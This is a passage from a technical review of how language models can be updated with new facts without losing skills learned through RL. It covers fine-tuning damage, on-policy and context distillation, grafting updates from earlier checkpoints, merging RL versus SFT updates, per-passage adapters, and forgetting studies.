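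Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better controls in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. They evaluated 16 models on 24 benchmarks and studied the internal activity of a few of the models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they measured how widely each layer spread its attention and what share of its output values were close to zero. The benchmarks differed most clearly in the share of near-zero values in the lower layers. But adding "Answer:" to the end of every prompt shrank these differences and changed the order of the benchmarks considerably. With or without the added word, knowledge and reasoning benchmarks didn't differ significantly.

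A second analysis did find a contrast between facts and reasoning. For Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 7 or 8 billion weights, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to predict the correct option before the model had written anything. On two factual tests, the classifiers' accuracy rose through the middle and later layers. On a logic test and a maths test, it stayed near the level of always guessing the most common option, except in Qwen, where it rose moderately from about layer 20. The contrast remained when both kinds of test used the same prompt template.

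The answers to factual questions became readable in the middle and later layers, which doesn't fit a division with facts in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. This doesn't show that the middle and later layers store the facts, because an earlier layer could have retrieved them and passed them on. For the maths questions, the model may not have computed the answer in any layer before it began writing. Wang and colleagues didn't remove or alter any part of the models, and describe their findings as associations rather than causes.

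None of these layer studies followed a model as it learned new documents. To find out where training puts facts and skills, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on documents with SFT and the other on reasoning with RL. They could then undo each update in one group of matrices at a time and test stored facts and reasoning separately, with random resets of the same size as a control. If facts depend on the middle MLP blocks and reasoning on attention, undoing the SFT update in the attention matrices should remove few facts, and undoing the RL update in the MLP blocks should do little harm to reasoning.

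## What separation would mean for the design of post-training

If training on facts and training on skills changed separate parts of a model's behaviour, a developer could do them in any order, or at the same time, and add up the results. Researchers have tried most of these arrangements. Several work well, but most of these could also work if the updates overlapped, and some work because they limit interference that separate updates wouldn't cause.

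### Adding documents to a finished model

The simplest way to update a post-trained model's knowledge is to train it further on new documents. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) measured how this affects the model's existing abilities. After fine-tuning on documents, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored nearly 15 points lower on instruction following and more than 25 points lower on maths. The abilities that post-training had improved most also declined most, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the earlier gain and the later loss. Scores on tests where post-training had made little difference, such as GPQA, hardly changed.

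Earlier work concludes that training on documents pulls a model back toward its pretrained behaviour. If the weights also move back toward their pretrained values, even a small part of a large update from learning facts could cancel much of the skill learned through reinforcement learning.

The usual precautions didn't help much. Adding a KL penalty or training on the model's own paraphrases of the documents led to about the same losses as ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA often reduced the losses, but the model then learned less from the documents.

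Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes a way to repair the damage afterwards. To build an assistant that knew its internal documents, the company trained Qwen3-8B on them, either alone or mixed with general chat data that the model had written itself, and then tried to restore the lost behaviour. The results are in per cent.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following (IFEval) |
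|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes an answer, and a teacher model gives a probability for each token of it. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Here the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts came from a general chat collection. Because the teacher gives feedback on every token, the method takes much less compute than RL. In a separate maths experiment, a student matched an RL-trained teacher in about a seventh to a tenth of the steps RL had taken.

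The score on company documents rose by 5 points during a stage that contained no company documents. The facts must already have been in the weights, and better chat behaviour probably helped the model express them. The post doesn't give the number of test questions, though, so some of the rise may be noise.

None of this requires separate updates, because distillation sets a target for the model's behaviour and any weights that produce it will do. The restoring update could overlap heavily with the fact update, as long as the model still knew the facts afterwards. The choice of prompts matters more than separation, because the original model doesn't know the new facts. If it were the teacher on questions about the documents, the student would be trained to forget those facts.

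There are probably also limits to how much damage the method can repair. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that it works only if student and teacher have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher can teach the student something new. A recent earlier version of the student should meet both conditions, but heavy training on documents could make the two less compatible. Thinking Machines Lab reports distillation results only for the model whose instruction-following score had fallen to 79%, not for the one that had fallen to 45%. It also proposes alternating between training on new documents and distillation, but its experiment covers only one round.

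Padmanabhan and colleagues try to prevent the damage instead. They give a frozen copy of the model the beginning of a document and have it predict the next sentence. The model being trained sees that sentence without the beginning and learns to make the same predictions. Suppose a biography says that Anya Briar Forger grew up in Princeton, and later mentions "Forger's home town of Princeton". The frozen copy predicts "Princeton" because it has read the beginning, so the model being trained has to learn the fact to match it. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores in instruction following and maths fell by less than 5 points, and the model learned more from the documents than with ordinary fine-tuning.

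This method uses the KL divergence from the teacher to the student (forward KL), while Thinking Machines Lab used the opposite direction (reverse KL). The direction matters a lot for new facts. Suppose the teacher gives "Princeton" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, forward KL pushes up the student's score for "Princeton" with a strength of 0.9. Reverse KL pushes it up with a strength of only 0.009, because it weights each token by the student's probability.

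Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, saw the same effect when they tested self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that can see the source material. The student learned far more new facts with forward KL than with reverse KL. This is a reason for caution about *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026), which describes using self-distillation with reverse KL to add knowledge. Reverse KL is better suited to restoring a skill, because the model still gives the right behaviour a reasonable probability.

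Distillation can also favour skills over facts at an earlier stage of training. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* reports that a modified form of distillation kept about 97% of the factual recall that ordinary training on text provides, with at least 1.6 times the reasoning performance.

### Learning facts on an earlier checkpoint

Another option is to keep the skilled model out of the document training altogether. Wu and colleagues take an earlier checkpoint, which they call the donor, fine-tune it on the new material, and add the resulting update to the post-trained model:

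$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{post}}+\lambda\,M\big(\theta_{\text{donor}}^{\text{SFT}}-\theta_{\text{donor}}\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ scales the update, and $M$ removes the small part of it that would most disturb the old abilities, as estimated from the Fisher information. This method is called grafting.

If $\lambda$ is 1 and nothing is removed, the same sum can be written in another order:

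$$\theta_{\text{post}}+\big(\theta_{\text{donor}}^{\text{SFT}}-\theta_{\text{donor}}\big)=\theta_{\text{donor}}^{\text{SFT}}+\big(\theta_{\text{post}}-\theta_{\text{donor}}\big).$$

The left side adds facts to a skilled model. The right side adds skills to a model that has learned the facts, as Fleshman and Van Durme did. Tang and colleagues' skill transfer has the same structure, with the model before RL as the donor. In their order test, the skill vector helped much more when they added it after SFT than before. Both papers therefore support learning facts on weights that don't yet contain the skill, a choice that wouldn't matter if the two updates were independent.

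Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model in which a gate divides each input between two experts, one for an old skill and one for a new task. If the gate sends a share $\varepsilon$ of each new-task input to the old expert, the old expert's gradient is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ times as long as the new expert's. This ratio is 1/19 when $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 1/4 when $\varepsilon=0.2$. They assume, citing earlier work, that post-training raises $\varepsilon$, so new training disturbs the old skill more.

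The test on facts used an invented world with 200 entities and 1,125 facts, with each fact turned into questions and answers in eight wordings. The skilled model was a reasoning version of Qwen3-1.7B, and the donor was its base version. Grafting taught nearly all the facts, as measured on new wordings, and kept the average score on three maths competitions at or above its starting level. SFT on the skilled model taught the facts equally well but lowered the maths score. Self-distillation preserved the maths score but taught fewer facts.

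The maths score partly measures new learning as well as retention, because the training data also contained 1,533 maths solutions from a stronger model. Every method used these solutions, so the comparison between methods is fair. All the facts came as questions and answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well grafting works with ordinary documents.

Removing the most sensitive part of the update gave better results than only scaling it down. With one version of the mask, removing 0.1% of the directions left accuracy at 99.5% on the facts and 39.0% on maths. This is evidence against full separation, because fully separate updates would have no interference to remove. But it also suggests that most of the interference comes from a very small part of the update, which is encouraging for adding updates together.

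The best donor may be a checkpoint from earlier in training than the base model. In maths experiments with OLMo-3-7B, which has many public checkpoints, an update from the base model worked best, followed by one from the checkpoint after SFT and then one from the checkpoint after DPO. Some checkpoints from before the end of pretraining did better than the base model, but the improvement wasn't steady, and Wu and colleagues expect a donor that is too far from the final model to stop working.

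### Training skills apart and merging them

Separate updates would also let a developer train several skills at once. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* proposes a method for this called Parallel-RL, based on its finding that RL updates for different tasks are nearly orthogonal. The developer runs RL separately for each task from the same starting model, then merges the updates. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over the starting model on six tests of maths, science, logic and code. These runs trained all the weights.

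| Training | 1.5-billion-weight model | 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| RL, one model per task | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| RL updates averaged | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| RL updates added | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Strongest component of each RL update | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| RL updates merged with TIES | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| RL updates added, then brief further training | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| RL on one task after another | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| SFT, one model per task | 5.5 | 3.8 |
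| SFT updates added | −9.2 | −16.4 |

The paper reports that simply adding the RL updates retains 94% to 95% of the specialists' performance. But the smaller starting model already had 80% of that performance, and the larger one had 90%. Addition therefore kept 71% of the improvement from RL in the smaller model and only about half in the larger one. If the updates didn't interfere, addition should have kept all of the improvement.

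TIES, an existing merging method, did better. It keeps only the largest changes in each update and resolves cases where the updates push a weight in opposite directions. Its advantage suggests that the RL updates conflict on some weights, even though their overall cosine similarity is close to zero.

The best results came from adding the updates and then training briefly on 5% of the original examples. This beat RL on one task after another by only half a point, so the main advantage is that the runs can happen in parallel. A developer can also remove or replace one skill without retraining the others. But adding SFT updates made both models worse than they were before any training.

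Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, found the same contrast with other models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on maths, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, then merged the specialists in pairs. Depending on the merging method, SFT specialists lost 18% to 22% of their performance on average, and RL specialists lost 7% to 17%. RL's advantage also held on three of the tasks in a smaller Llama model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. But RL didn't remove every conflict, as the RL specialist for puzzles lost 24% even with the best merging methods.

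They also ran a control that many of these studies lack, comparing a move of each specialist's weights toward the merged model with a random move of the same length. The random moves did little harm to either kind of specialist. Moves toward the merged model harmed the SFT specialists but not the RL ones. So SFT updates conflict partly because of their direction, not just their size. Ren and colleagues infer that RL makes updates for different tasks orthogonal. Their result supports a weaker claim, that an RL update for one task harms another about as little as a random change of the same small size.

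Part of the difference in size comes from the training text. On maths, the SFT update had a length of 6.5, compared with 2.36 for supervised training on the model's own correct answers and 0.78 for RL. Switching to the model's own text therefore shortened the update by a factor of 2.8, and switching from there to RL shortened it by a further factor of 3.

Ren and colleagues attribute some of the remaining difference to RL updates getting smaller as the model improves. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, and the reward is 1 or 0, the average size of the advantage before rescaling is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 when the model is right half the time and 0.02 when it is right 99% of the time. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its advantages shrink more slowly, from 1 to 0.2. SFT updates also get smaller for each token as it becomes more probable, so Ren and colleagues aren't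 quite right to describe them as constant. But a written solution always contains some wording that the model can't predict, so SFT keeps updating the model after it can solve the problem.

The results are good news for combining several RL runs, but none of these specialists had learned new facts.

### How large developers combine their models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes separate expert models for areas such as maths, coding, agents and instruction following, each trained with SFT and then RL with GRPO. DeepSeek then uses on-policy distillation to train a single model to reproduce the experts' behaviour.

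*InfiX-V1* (2026) merges the weights of several SFT models into one student, then distils a set of RL specialists into that student. This is the reverse of what the merging experiments would suggest, since RL models merged better than SFT models in those experiments.

Neither pipeline combines the RL experts by adding their weight updates. This doesn't prove that addition would fail, because distillation can also correct mistakes that a merged model would make, but the success of distillation isn't evidence for separation either. Both pipelines divide the work by subject or type of task, and each DeepSeek expert learns whatever facts and skills its area requires.

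### Keeping facts in separate weights

A developer can also separate facts from skills by design. In *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection*, Yue, Su and colleagues (2026) freeze the model and train a small LoRA adapter for each passage of about 100 words. When the model is uncertain about the next token, a keyword search finds the three most relevant passages, and the system temporarily adds their adapters to the model's last MLP block.

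They tested this on 300 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for Llama-3.2-1B, except for StrategyQA, where it shows accuracy.

| Method | ComplexWebQuestions | HotpotQA | Quasar-T | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 16.3 | 17.0 | 28.0 | 43.3 |
| One LoRA for all passages | 21.7 | 7.7 | 21.3 | 55.3 |
| Retrieval plus adapters (PRAG) | 25.0 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
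| Separate adapters | 24.7 | 18.0 | 31.3 | 56.7 |

Across two models and all measures, the separate adapters were best or tied for best in 11 of 14 comparisons. But each test had only 300 questions, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence of a difference. The separate adapters' clearest advantage was over a single adapter for all the passages, which they beat by about 10 points on both HotpotQA and Quasar-T.

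The method doesn't depend on facts and skills having different directions. The original weights never change, and the adapters are active only when the model is uncertain. Because the adapters are in the last block, they can't disturb the computation in earlier layers. But earlier layers can't use the new facts until the model has written them down and reads them back. Yue and colleagues found that adapters in more layers did worse, but their test reused stored attention values that no longer matched the changed layers, so it doesn't show that the last layer is the best place for facts.

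If each adapter covers all three matrices of the block, it has about 123,000 weights. The adapters for the 27,613 passages in the experiment would then have 3.4 billion weights in total, nearly three times as many as the model itself. Plain retrieval was faster, at 1.9 seconds per question compared with 2.7, and used about a third of the memory.

Outdated facts may also be a problem, because a model that is confident in an old answer won't trigger the search. The tests used models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights and measured question answering, so we don't know how the adapters would affect a skill learned through RL.

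### Mixing supervised training and RL

Some methods alternate between SFT and RL during a single training run, so that the model can learn from outside text whenever RL stops improving it. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with maths problems. During RL, its method (MIFO) collects the problems that the model rarely solves and obtains correct solutions from a stronger source. It then switches to SFT on those solutions.

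MIFO protects what the model learned from RL by freezing the parts that RL changed most and applying the SFT loss only to tokens about which the model is uncertain. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain alternation between SFT and RL averaged 34.0% on six tests. Freezing alone raised this to 38.4%, selecting tokens alone to 39.2%, and the two together to 40.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, MIFO averaged 54.3%, about the same as the best earlier method (54.1%), but used only 1.5% as much SFT data and a fifth as much RL data.

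The gain from freezing suggests that SFT and RL interfere with each other in some of the same weights, since freezing wouldn't help if they already changed different ones. However, freezing any part of the model makes the SFT update smaller, which could explain some of the gain, and the ablation doesn't include a run that freezes an equally large random part. Yuan and colleagues also choose what to freeze by the norm of the change in each weight matrix, without adjusting for the matrix's size. This probably favours the large MLP matrices, even if RL changed every matrix to a similar degree.

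Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which they randomly undid half of the weight changes after training, supports the explanation based on size. The RL model's average score fell from 35.5% to 29.9%, while the SFT model's fell only from 29.3% to 28.4%. SFT seems to move the weights much further than it needs to, so a developer can restrict its updates without losing much. Yuan and colleagues point out that if RL made the larger updates, it might instead damage what the model learned from SFT.

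Their SFT data taught reasoning and not new facts. The closest equivalent for facts is GRIN, which also combines the two kinds of training.

### When an update no longer fits

A skill vector is meaningful only in a model whose weights still play much the same roles as in the model the vector came from. Models pretrained separately don't meet this condition, even if they have the same architecture. Two models trained from the same base model usually meet it at first, but may stop meeting it after further training.

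Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give an example of how this can go wrong. They mixed the weights of three post-trained models with those of earlier checkpoints, which shrinks the post-training update. This slightly improved OpenThinker-7B, but even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse, and OpenThinker3-7B became much worse. Wu and colleagues had used the same operation after short fine-tuning runs, and it improved their models. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models had moved too far from the earlier checkpoints. If so, adding and scaling updates is much safer after a short training run than after a long one.

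Running RL after injecting new facts carries a different risk. RL can improve recall, but ordinary GRPO badly damaged recall in the GRIN experiments. For older facts, Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models and counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. An average score can hide such losses, because newly correct answers offset them.

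When base models went through reasoning training, overall losses were generally low, but moderate for general knowledge (roughly 10% to 20% of questions) and higher for questions about culture. Harmon and colleagues group SFT and RL together here, so the result doesn't show which caused the losses. Some models had also stopped giving answers in the expected form, which can look like forgetting.

Their correction for guessing probably also leaves some answers counted as forgotten when they weren't. An unchanged model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score 50%. If it guesses afresh each time, 12.5% of its answers will change from right to wrong between two tests. The correction subtracts only 8.3%, so about 4% of the questions would still count as forgotten. The correction treats a lucky guess as no more likely than any other answer to be wrong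 the next time, but the model is more likely to fail on questions whose answers it doesn't know.

### What to rely on and what to test

Ordinary fine-tuning on documents is likely to damage a post-trained model's skills, and LoRA or a KL penalty won't reliably prevent it. Facts that change often are better kept in a searchable collection if longer prompts are acceptable. When facts have to go into the weights, it is safer to teach them to a checkpoint without the skill and add the skill afterwards, or to restore the skill by distillation. Developers should save the weights before and after every training stage, because skill vectors, grafting and distillation all depend on earlier checkpoints.

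We don't yet know which of these methods is best, because Thinking Machines Lab, Wu and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues used different models and different kinds of facts, and didn't compare their methods with one another. The knowledge experiments also used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Before choosing, a developer should try all three methods on a small set of real documents, using the same amount of compute for each.

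The trial should test new facts, old facts and the skill separately, and count gains and losses question by question. It should also test instruction following, which can collapse even when the model has learned the documents well. It should try merged updates at several strengths, since full strength was often not best. A randomly rotated copy of the skill vector can serve as the control.

Repeated updates need a separate test because the experiments with new facts mostly cover a single round. A developer who plans monthly updates could run several rounds in advance on older documents, adding the same skill vector each time. If the vector's benefit shrinks from round to round, the model's weights have probably moved too far from those on which RL produced the vector, and the developer needs to run RL again.
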